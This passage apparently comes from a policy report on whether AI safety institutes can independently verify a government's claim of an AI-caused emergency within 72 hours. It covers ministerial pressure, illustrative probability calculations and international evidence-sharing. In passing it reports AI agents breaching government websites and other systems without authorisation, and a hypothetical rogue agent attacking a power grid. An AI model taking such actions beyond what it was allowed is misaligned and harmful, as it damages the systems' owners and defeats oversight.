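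The inquiry also heard a claim that would be harder to check than OpenAI's admission. Anthropic said it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Investigators need the records of a breach to confirm that it happened, but they would need access to the whole collection of transcripts to confirm that there were no others, because they would have to repeat Anthropic's search or at least test it on a sample.

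### How much anyone could know in 72 hours

The legislature in the hypothetical blackout has 72 hours. The main stages in these three cases took much longer, with the partial exception of UK AISI's.

| Time from the unauthorised activity until | Hugging Face | UK AISI | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detected it | About two days | Up to three days | Up to eight weeks |
| The operator knew that the agents were its own | Almost a week | Up to three days | Up to eight weeks |
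| An outside investigator published findings | About six weeks | Review by METR planned | Government review's findings unpublished |

In an emergency, the 72-hour deadline would probably start later, when the government makes its announcement. By then somebody would have noticed the damage, and the deadline looks more reasonable if the agent's operator has come forward and preserved its records. UK AISI knew on the first morning that one of its agents had targeted a real project. Wijk and colleagues wrote a first private report after their initial two-day visit to OpenAI.

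However, the investigators had a head start on that first report because OpenAI had copied the contents of the message board nine days before they arrived. They also revised the report substantially as they got more data. Until their third visit, for example, they mistook part of a leading agent's name for a stage in the agents' project. Legislators who receive a finding after three days should expect similar errors.

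With full cooperation, an institute might be able to report in time that an AI agent had been inside the grid operator's network, and whose agent it was. Ruling out human direction would take longer, and confirming that the danger was over would be harder still. After four weeks and with about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues still could not account for all the agents' communication.

Asking for a narrow finding first would therefore make sense. The Decoder notes that METR has suggested limited initial investigations to give the public basic facts sooner. A legislature could ask within three days which records the investigators had seen, whether those records showed an AI agent at work, and which explanations were still open. If no operator had come forward, investigators might only be able to answer most questions by saying that nobody knew yet.

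Faster reporting by developers would help. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If a 72-hour deadline had started when those 48 hours did, a verifier would have had one day left. The warning also has to reach the verifier. If Australia's parliament had faced a vote 72 hours after OpenAI's email arrived, it would have voted about six days before anyone told the country's AI Safety Institute.

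## Dependence on ministers and the White House

In the blackout case, an institute might get the logs, read them correctly and finish within 72 hours. If its finding contradicted the government's claim, ministers might still be able to replace its director, reassign its staff or forbid it to publish. Both leading institutes are part of the executive, and in 2026 both governments used their control over them, the American government much more harshly.

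### What pressure does to a finding

In a hypothetical case, a legislator thinks the government's claim is equally likely to be true or false. She believes the institute confirms 90% of true claims and mistakenly confirms 10% of false ones. Out of 100 true and 100 false claims, it would confirm 90 true ones and 10 false ones. Since 90 of those 100 confirmed claims would be true, the institute's confirmation should raise her belief in the government's claim from 50% to 90%.

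Now suppose that ministers pressure the institute into confirming 60% of false claims. It still confirms 90 of the true claims, but also 60 of the false ones. Only 90 of the 150 confirmed claims are true, so confirmation raises her belief only slightly, to 60%.

A refusal to confirm keeps most of its value as evidence. The institute would now refuse to confirm 10 true claims and 40 false ones, so a refusal should lower her belief in a claim to 20%. But she has to hear about the refusal, and a government that controls publication can keep it unpublished. She couldn't then distinguish it from an ongoing investigation.

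| Situation | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Belief after confirmation | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Pressure to confirm | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| She can't tell which of these applies | 90% | 35% on average | 72% | 13% |
| Pressure to play the danger down | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

In the third row, she thinks there is an even chance that ministers have pressured the institute, so its confirmation raises her confidence in the claim only to 72%. This is true even if the institute is honest and nobody has tried to influence it. The last row covers a government that would prefer there to be no emergency. In that case, a refusal to confirm is weak evidence against the claim, because the institute also refuses to confirm most true claims.

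Nobody knows the real percentages. Legislators would have to guess them from how each government has treated its institute.

### Two directors in three months

Congress approves the US centre's regular funding, but the administration sets its role. NIST says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated the centre as industry's main contact in government, and that Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks.

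In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post relied on anonymous sources, who said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

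Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder account. Her sources, also unnamed, said Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The accounts differ on whether he had started and who made the decision, but in both the administration dropped its own choice within days.

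If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because he had worked for a company that the administration was fighting. Any successor would have reason to be careful about findings that favoured such a company. A conflict of interest could be a legitimate reason for his losing the job, since a verifier's director should not judge a former employer's model. But a director can step aside from those cases, and the centre did not bar everyone from the industry: its head of AI safety had come from OpenAI.

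His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had introduced him in April simply as the next director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration had not said why he left. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later wrote that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The evidence for that is thin, because the department confirmed only a resignation.

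Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting head while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks, but almost sixteen weeks later the Associated Press reported that there still wasn't one. Nothing suggests that Raman has distorted a finding. But a vacancy lets the administration choose the centre's next head during an emergency, when it would know what finding it wanted.

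### The halt on published assessments

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, again from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put that month's executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. His office later asked developers to withhold new models from Britain.

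The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a fair concern, since a detailed report on which model hacks best could help criminals as well as defenders. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the order. A spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

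The halt was only partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Six days later the centre and UK AISI released a joint study of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers published the study a week after the model's release and labelled it preliminary, which is how a verifier should handle an early finding. The centre also helped write the October incident practices, so the Associated Press exaggerated in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

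Both July assessments were of Chinese models. If that reflects a policy, the centre could probably publish a finding against a Chinese system that Washington had blamed for an attack, but might not be allowed to publish one about an American system. It is unclear how much the halt changed, however. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". As examples of its public work, he cited two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and praised that work for helping American businesses avoid unsafe models (Budd, 2026).

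Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the centre no longer published results on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party propaganda, even though the AI Action Plan had required it to study this.

### A decision made without a public finding

The order of 12 June that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable was the closest the United States came to a claimed AI emergency in this period. The government cited a danger and used an exceptional power with immediate effect. Five Democratic senators complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August that the Commerce Department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow finding about one way to bypass the safeguards. The department then negotiated with Anthropic in private for eighteen days.

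Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes a struggle among people the president listened to, including business leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says Wiles had not usually dealt with day-to-day AI policy. Government technical experts had therefore probably examined the model, but they had published no finding that Congress and the public could use to judge whether the order was justified.

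The White House also left the centre out of other work that summer. NDTV notes that the centre was absent from Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, though the Commerce Department took part.

In August members of Congress pressed for explanations. The five senators asked which officials judged a model's risk, what part the centre played, and whether independent experts could take part in testing, and requested an answer within 30 days. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the two directors' departures, the removal of the web page about testing agreements and the block on reports, and gave him until 1 September. The letters were not subpoenas, so the officials could decline to answer without penalty. Khanna's letter also quoted the Kimi K3 assessment to press Lutnick about Chinese models, a small example of how legislators can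 use a published finding.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House". The article did not name the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The story is plausible given the events of the summer, but its only sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.

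An informal arrangement is in some ways worse than a formal one. If Trump had moved the centre into the White House by executive order, Congress could have read the order and asked who would approve the centre's reports. An informal request may leave no document to ask about, and staff who refused it would find it hard to show what they had refused.

Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might politicise decisions, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The article gives no example of an altered finding. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the president announced the new force in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think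 tank, argued that this arrangement treats the safety of models as a security matter for the executive to decide in secret.

### Britain's institute moves to the centre of government

The British institute had a quieter year. There is no public record of ministers dismissing its head over a finding or telling it to stop publishing, but they did move it much closer to the prime minister.

When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, he abolished the science ministry, which had housed the institute. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July. The fact sheet also announced an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to drive the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth.

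The institute therefore shares a department with officials whose job is to spread the use of AI. It had a similar problem in the science ministry, which also promoted the industry. Its move to the Cabinet Office creates a new problem, because that department has long coordinated the response to national emergencies through COBR committee meetings. In the blackout case, the officials preparing the argument for emergency powers and the scientists checking it could work for the same department, and perhaps for the same minister.

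Jade Leung also works for both the institute and the Taskforce. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September the government announced that she would leave those full-time roles for personal reasons and become the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The overlap therefore began before this appointment, and may be smaller now. But in an emergency she could advise the centre of government on how serious the threat was while holding a senior position at the body meant to check the government's account. She could step aside from one role, but the announcement mentioned no rule requiring this.

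The institute's links to intelligence go back further. Its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer. That experience would help an investigator who had to read secret evidence, but foreign governments might trust the finding less.

The institute has shown some willingness to speak openly. After the July changes, its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, Raconteur reported. This criticised the prime minister's first big decision, although it concerned staffing and not a test result. The institute also kept publishing, and thirteen days after the transfer it released the embarrassing report on its own agents.

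This record makes the British institute more credible than the American one, but that credibility depends on ministers' restraint. A prime minister can reorganise departments without a prior vote in Parliament. Ministers run the department that funds the institute, and Labour has not carried out its 2024 promise to make the institute an arm's-length body. If a future minister told the institute to withhold a report, no statute written for it would prevent this.

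### The case for staying close

Many people who care about the institutes want them closer to political power. The Associated Press notes the argument that contact with the president's circle could give the American centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Its distance from that circle did little to help it in June, when it had apparently tested the model in question but hardly anyone with influence seems to have used the results.

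Britain is the better example. Transformer found that UK AISI appeared to have more influence across government than the US centre, partly because of its staff's government links. UK AISI is also much better funded. When the US government restricted its access to new models, a minister who attends cabinet lobbied to restore it and, according to LBC, succeeded. An independent institute at a university might have learned of the restriction from the press and had no minister to lobby for it.

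Closeness may also stop a government from making a false claim. If the prime minister is about to announce that a rogue AI has attacked the grid, an institute adviser in the room can tell him that the logs are equally consistent with a stolen password. That might do more good than a critical report published two weeks later. But the public would never hear about the advice, and so would have no more reason than before to trust the institute the next time it agreed with ministers.

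These benefits matter most when an institute checks a developer, but its ties to ministers are the main reason to doubt the institute when it checks its own government.

### Two British bodies that managed it

A body can be part of a ministry and still be independent in practice. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) is part of the Department for Transport, which funds it, and the transport secretary appoints its inspectors. Yet people rarely dismiss its crash findings as the government's version of events.

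The main reason is the law. Legislation requires the AAIB to investigate accidents and serious incidents involving civil aircraft in Britain, so it doesn't wait for a minister to ask. The law also forbids it to take instructions from anyone on how to conduct an investigation. Its inspectors can enter the site, seize the flight recorders and question witnesses, and it is an offence to obstruct them. It must publish its final report. Under international aviation rules, the countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can send representatives, who would notice if the report left out something important. The AAIB's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for witnesses to talk.

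In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed at an air show in Shoreham, England, killing 11 people. The AAIB published its first facts within two weeks and its full report about 18 months later. During the investigation, it recommended changes to how the Civil Aviation Authority, which is sponsored by the same department as the AAIB, regulated air displays. The police had to apply to the High Court to get the AAIB's evidence for a criminal inquiry, and the court gave them cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to AAIB inspectors.

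The comparison with the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has limits. A transport secretary seldom gains emergency powers from a crash, so ministers have less reason to interfere in its investigations. The AAIB also leaves purely military crashes to a defence body, and it had decades to build its reputation, unlike an AI institute founded in 2023.

The laboratory at Porton Down faced a harder test, with fewer legal protections. It is part of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, an agency of the Ministry of Defence. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The laboratory identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. The prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament on 12 March that Russia was very probably responsible. Her foreign secretary, Boris Johnson,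 then gave a German broadcaster the impression that Porton Down's scientists had told him the source was undoubtedly Russian.

On 3 April the agency's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, told Sky News that the laboratory had identified the substance as a military-grade Novichok but had "not identified the precise source". He said the government had used other sources to reach its conclusion, and that probably only a state could have made the substance. The Foreign Office deleted a tweet that had said the laboratory's analysis showed the Novichok came from Russia. Aitkenhead's statement embarrassed ministers, and Moscow exploited it, but he kept his job.

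He separated the question his scientists had answered from one they hadn't, without contradicting the government's conclusion. An institute would have to do the same if its logs showed an AI agent inside the grid but not who had sent it. But he spoke 22 days after May's statement to Parliament, and by then Britain had expelled 23 Russian diplomats and its allies had expelled more than 100. A legislature with 72 hours to decide would have voted long before he spoke.

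Two successes are limited evidence, because a laboratory that stays silent leaves no record of what it might have said. Britain also has a well-documented failure, in the department where UK AISI now sits. In 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, a Cabinet Office body that assesses intelligence for ministers, oversaw the text of a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. In 2016 the official inquiry into the war, led by Sir John Chilcot, found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also found that the committee should have made clear to Tony Blair, then prime minister, that the intelligence had not established his claims beyond doubt. The committee's members were experienced and had excellent access to Blair.

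### Which protections the institutes have

Several things made the AAIB's and Porton Down's independence possible, and the institutes have only a few of them.

| Protection | AAIB | Porton Down, 2018 | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law against instructions from ministers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duty to investigate unasked | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evidence in its own hands | Yes, by legal power | Yes, the samples | Only its own tests | Only its own tests |
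| Duty to publish | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outsiders who can check the result | Foreign representatives | International inspectors | Some, by agreement | Some, by agreement |
| A head who can speak in public | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |

Porton Down shows that a body can manage without the legal protections if it has some of the others. Its scientists had the poison itself, so they did not depend on a minister's summary of the evidence. They also knew that outsiders would check their work, which could have exposed an exaggerated finding within days. Britain had invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international body that enforces the ban on such weapons, to test samples independently. On 12 April the organisation confirmed the identity of the chemical without naming a culprit.

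UK AISI would often lack both advantages. If it had already tested the model, it could compare the government's account with its own results. For the incident itself, it would probably rely on logs that someone else had selected, and nobody outside the government might see the same ones. It could still say which questions it had answered. Its staff are civil servants, bound by a code that requires honesty and objectivity, which its director could cite when refusing to go further than the evidence. However, the code does not give staff a right to publish.

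The American centre is in a weaker position. To do what Aitkenhead did, its acting director would have to tell reporters that the president's claim went beyond the centre's evidence. He would be doing so after an administration order not to publish, and while holding his post only temporarily. Burns's removal shows how quickly the White House can act when it objects to someone. The acting director might speak out anyway, but if he confirmed the president's claim instead, people who knew this history would have good reason to put their confidence in the result closer to 60% than to 90%.

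## Sharing evidence and reaching a joint finding

The White House can replace the head of the American centre but not British or Canadian officials, so people would have better grounds for believing a claimed American emergency if a foreign institute also confirmed it. Those grounds would be stronger if the foreign institute had its own evidence than if it relied on the American centre's.

### What a second institute adds

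The legislator in the earlier example thinks a government's claim is equally likely to be true or false. Two institutes examine the claim, and each confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. They work from separate evidence. For example, one has the developer's logs and the other has the grid operator's.

Out of 100 true claims, the first institute confirms 90, and the second confirms 81 of those 90. Out of 100 false claims, the first confirms 10, and the second confirms one of those 10. Of the 82 claims that both institutes confirm, 81 are true, so a double confirmation should raise her belief that a claim is true from 50% to about 99%.

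If the second institute only reads the first one's report and agrees with it, the two confirm the same 90 true claims and 10 false ones. Her belief stays at 90%, and would stay there even if all ten members of the Network signed.

| Situation | True claims both confirm | False claims both confirm | Belief after both confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, separate evidence | 81% | 1% | 99% |
| Both honest, second repeats the first | 90% | 10% | 90% |
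| Both honest, even chance of either | 85.5% | 5.5% | 94% |
| First under pressure to confirm, second honest with separate evidence | 81% | 6% | 93% |
| First under pressure, second repeats it | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| First under pressure, second has separate evidence but confirms 80% of false claims out of loyalty | 81% | 48% | 63% |

Two teams that read the same logs fall between the first two rows. Each can catch the other's errors, but if someone removed a file before either team saw the logs, both will probably make the same mistake.

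The institutes may also disagree. If both are honest and equally reliable, one confirmation and one refusal return the legislator's belief that the emergency is real to 50%. If she knows that the first institute is under pressure to confirm, a refusal by the second should lower her belief to 14%. She could therefore learn more from a foreign institute's refusal than from its confirmation, but only if somebody publishes the refusal.

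### Three joint exercises

The Network's members have practised working together three times. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's first result on maths problems for schoolchildren was 89.9%, more than five percentage points below the American one. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the Americans and 94.8% for the British.

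This test used a public model and school arithmetic, and nobody had a reason to withhold information. Institutes that disagreed in an emergency would have to rule out equally trivial causes before they could debate anything important. Encouragingly, the institutes found the cause once they shared their logs, but they might not be allowed to share a developer's logs.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards hold up in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine members as participants, all except the United States. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and translated more than 6,000 prompts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin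 tests. The other members mostly judged answers that Singapore had collected, so for most languages the exercise produced several assessments of the same evidence.

The Network's third exercise, published in July 2025, is the most relevant because it tested AI agents. The same nine members took part. The United States was again not listed, although the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources records that American representatives attended the Network's meeting that month. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, though some failures were technical.

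For a verifier, how the members judged those results matters more than the scores. Two AI models that marked the agents' transcripts disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether a transcript showed harm. Investigators of a real incident could disagree in the same way about whether an agent had overstepped its instructions.

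Britain, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia ran the exercise's hacking tests on two more models, which the members call Model E and Model F. Of 79 fairly easy tasks, Model E solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same with 45. An institute that gave a suspect model only one attempt at each task could easily misjudge what the model can do. Faults in the test machines also appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed.

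UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, mixes up two models. It reports that Model F's accuracy fell as testers made its output more random, while Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues' full report states the reverse. The mistake does no harm when both models are anonymous, but in an emergency it could direct legislators to the wrong company's model.

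The exercises are good evidence that institutes in several countries can agree on a method, run it and explain why their results differ. But the institutes always agreed on the models and tasks beforehand, and most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. No member had to hand over confidential evidence about a live event, protect an intelligence source or finish within 72 hours. The United States, which would probably hold the most important evidence, took part only in the first and smallest exercise.

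### From San Diego to Seoul

The US centre hosted a meeting of the members in San Diego in December 2025. Most of what they agreed would help a verifier. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points of agreement, including stating uncertainty, giving enough detail for others to repeat the work, checking transcripts for faults, and writing headline findings that policymakers can understand. The members did not settle what information evaluators should share, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

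The network's members completed their first best-practice guide at their next technical meeting, in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) covers only automated tests of models, in which software marks the answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results, nearly all of which an incident verifier would need. The omissions are reasonable because the guide is meant for outside evaluators who are starting with simple tests. The members plan to work on agents next.

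Individual members took up some of the open questions. The AI Security Institute reports that France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, and then to start with light tests. This is also good advice for evaluators who have three days to report to a legislature.

Britain coordinated the Network's work in 2026. The role includes helping to shape measurement methods, supporting partners, and leading efforts to turn agreed points into detailed guidance. The published descriptions of the role don't mention calling an emergency meeting, asking a member for evidence or issuing a finding in the Network's name. British officials could still call their nine counterparts and propose a joint investigation, and in a serious emergency they probably would. But if Britain had made the emergency claim,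 the coordinator would be organising a check on its own government.

### How information moves now

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes qualified each of the four areas of work in their founding mission statement with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member can therefore choose what to share, or share nothing, without breaking a promise.

The Canadian institute has come closest to describing a system for sharing sensitive material. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from ISED, the ministry that houses the institute, distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, trusted bodies and developers. It suggests that details of a jailbreak could go securely to government institutions such as the Network's members, while the public gets only a general description. The post is advice about sharing test results, and it creates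 no secure channel or duty to use one.

The strongest link is between the UK and US institutes. On 1 April 2024, their governments signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institutes would share information on the capabilities and risks of AI models, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. That November, the institutes published results from parallel tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes these as "separate but complementary tests", and that kind of separation makes a second opinion valuable. The institutes' joint study of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that cooperation survived the change of American administration.

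The link also depends on wider politics. A US–UK technology deal of September 2025 provided for closer work between the institutes, but by December the US had reportedly suspended it over trade disagreements. Britain also made agreements with Canada and Singapore in 2024. These arrangements mainly cover research and testing, and none is known to oblige a government to hand over logs after an attack.

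Urgent evidence about a cyberattack would more likely travel between security agencies. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia share intelligence with New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance, so four of the Network's ten members already have a secret channel. An institute would see evidence shared there only if its own country's security agencies passed it on. The agencies can also reach public conclusions together, though not always quickly. Britain and the United States took more than seven months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in June 2017.

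### Why a member might not share what it knows

An institute might have no right to share a developer's evidence. Developers lend unreleased models and describe their safeguards on the understanding that the institute will protect their secrets. The detailed testing agreements are mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which ones allow an institute to pass material to a foreign partner, or whether any include an exception for emergencies. Even in the third exercise, which involved no suspected wrongdoing, the members published results without naming the models.

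The European Commission has the strongest powers to obtain evidence, but the law limits its ability to share it. Article 78 of the AI Act lets it exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI and the US centre are not regulators, so the Commission's lawyers might conclude that it can't send either of them a developer's logs.

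Classified evidence is hard to share because the agency that supplies it normally decides who else may see it. If a British finding rested on an American intercept, Britain would need American permission to show the intercept to Japan or Kenya. Close partners can face the same obstacle. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, a Swedish prosecutor refused to set up a joint investigation team with Denmark and Germany because some of Sweden's evidence was secret for national security reasons. The three countries investigated separately, and Sweden and Denmark closed their cases in 2024 without publicly naming a culprit.

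Export controls could prevent investigators from using the model. Under the American restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a British investigator use Mythos, even on a computer in California. The restrictions had no publicly known exemption for incident investigators, though governments can write such exemptions. About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since 2017, it has exempted technology exchanged in response to a cyber incident from some of its controls on hacking tools.

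Members also differ greatly in what they can contribute. Only three ran the hacking tests in the third exercise. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. These contributions were useful, but an institute that can write a good test may not have a team that can examine a grid operator's server. In a real investigation, two or three members would probably do the work and the others would decide whether to sign the finding. A legislator who saw ten signatures might wrongly assume that ten institutes had investigated independently.

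Finally, the members have published no rule for adopting a joint finding, so outsiders do not know whether a majority would be enough, whether one member could block publication, or whether a dissenting member could publish its reasons under the Network's name. In San Diego, the members listed the points they agreed on and treated the rest as open questions, which works well for discussing methods. If they did the same after an attack, they might agree that an AI agent had been inside the attacked network but leave open whether anyone had sent it. That could be an honest and useful answer. But members that wanted to avoid a quarrel could also list their most important disagreement as an open question, and a legislator would not learn that one institute had seen evidence against the claim.

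### Would an ally contradict an ally?

On the morning of 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spain's government blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group, and the UN Security Council voted unanimously that day for a resolution naming ETA as the attacker. The bombers turned out to be Islamist militants. Spanish police made the first arrests on 13 March, the day before a general election.

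Spain was a member of the Council, and the other fourteen members had little or no evidence of their own. They voted to show sympathy and endorsed what the Spanish government had told them. Members of the Network could do the same for a partner that had just suffered a deadly blackout, and the pressure to show solidarity would be greatest in the first 72 hours.

Allies often express their doubts in private. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on an informant known as Curveball, who had told German intelligence about mobile weapons laboratories. German officials later said they had warned the Americans that they could not vouch for his story. Germany publicly opposed the war but did not publicly discredit him before the invasion. An institute whose government was friendlier to the country claiming an emergency would find it even harder to speak out.

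Britain would also have a practical reason for caution, since UK AISI needs access to American models to do its work. When the White House asked developers to hold back new models in September 2026, British ministers played the matter down in public and lobbied in private. That may have been the best way to regain access. But a government that avoided a public dispute over its testers' access would probably hesitate to let them announce that an emergency claimed by the president was unfounded.

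An ally is therefore unlikely to contradict the claim directly. It would more probably decline to comment, or say that it had not seen enough evidence. A careful legislator could still infer from either response that the ally had probably not found good evidence for the claim, because an ally that had would have strong reason to announce it.

### The same blackout, announced by four governments

Suppose first that the US government announces that a rogue AI agent has caused the blackout, and Congress has 72 hours to vote on emergency powers. The American centre confirms the claim, but because its leaders depend on the White House, the confirmation raises legislators' belief only to 60%. An honest British confirmation based on separate evidence would raise it to 93%. UK AISI would struggle to get that evidence in time, because the developer, the grid operator and the intelligence agencies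 would all be American. It might already have tested the model or an earlier version, in which case it could say whether the model was capable of the alleged attack. If the developer sells the model in Europe, the Commission could demand records from it without asking the White House, but would have to act unusually fast and justify the request as a check on compliance with the AI Act. Congress would most likely vote with a foreign opinion about the model's abilities but no independent foreign finding about the attack.

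The Network would be better suited to verifying a British claim. The grid operator's logs would be in Britain and the developer's would probably be in the United States, so each institute could begin with evidence that the other government didn't control. If legislators can't tell whether ministers have pressured UK AISI, its confirmation brings their confidence in the claim to 72%, and a separate, honest American confirmation would raise that to 96%. They would have more reason to believe the American centre if it admitted that an American company's agent had done the damage, since that would hurt American industry. Getting the developer and the White House to cooperate within three days would be difficult. If the centre refused to confirm the claim, people would also wonder whether it was protecting the company.

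If a smaller member such as Kenya made the claim, it would have a strong reason to invite foreign investigators because it would need their help. A larger partner would also risk less by contradicting Kenya than by contradicting the United States. The Network could therefore probably expose false claims by smaller members most easily, if the larger members gave the case enough attention. But the visiting team might do nearly all the technical work, in which case the joint finding would rest on a single investigation and justify about 90% confidence rather than 99%. The claimant would also depend on a foreign developer to preserve and share its logs, and Australia's experience with the Medicare portal shows that a smaller country can wait a long time just to learn of an incident.

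The claim could also come from China, which is not a member of the Network. China has its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but no known agreement gives the Network access to its evidence. Members could test a Chinese open-weight model, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and an American developer could search its records if China accused one of the developer's agents. But foreigners would have only the evidence Beijing released about what happened inside the Chinese grid, and a confirmation that merely repeated it would add almost nothing to Beijing's announcement.

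### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a direct communication channel for incidents, separate from a wider dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' statements. The American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". Neither government defined an incident, announced a start date or specified what information each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

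On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the wider dialogue to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually give American and Chinese testers some shared methods. Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further around a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The day before the summit began, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

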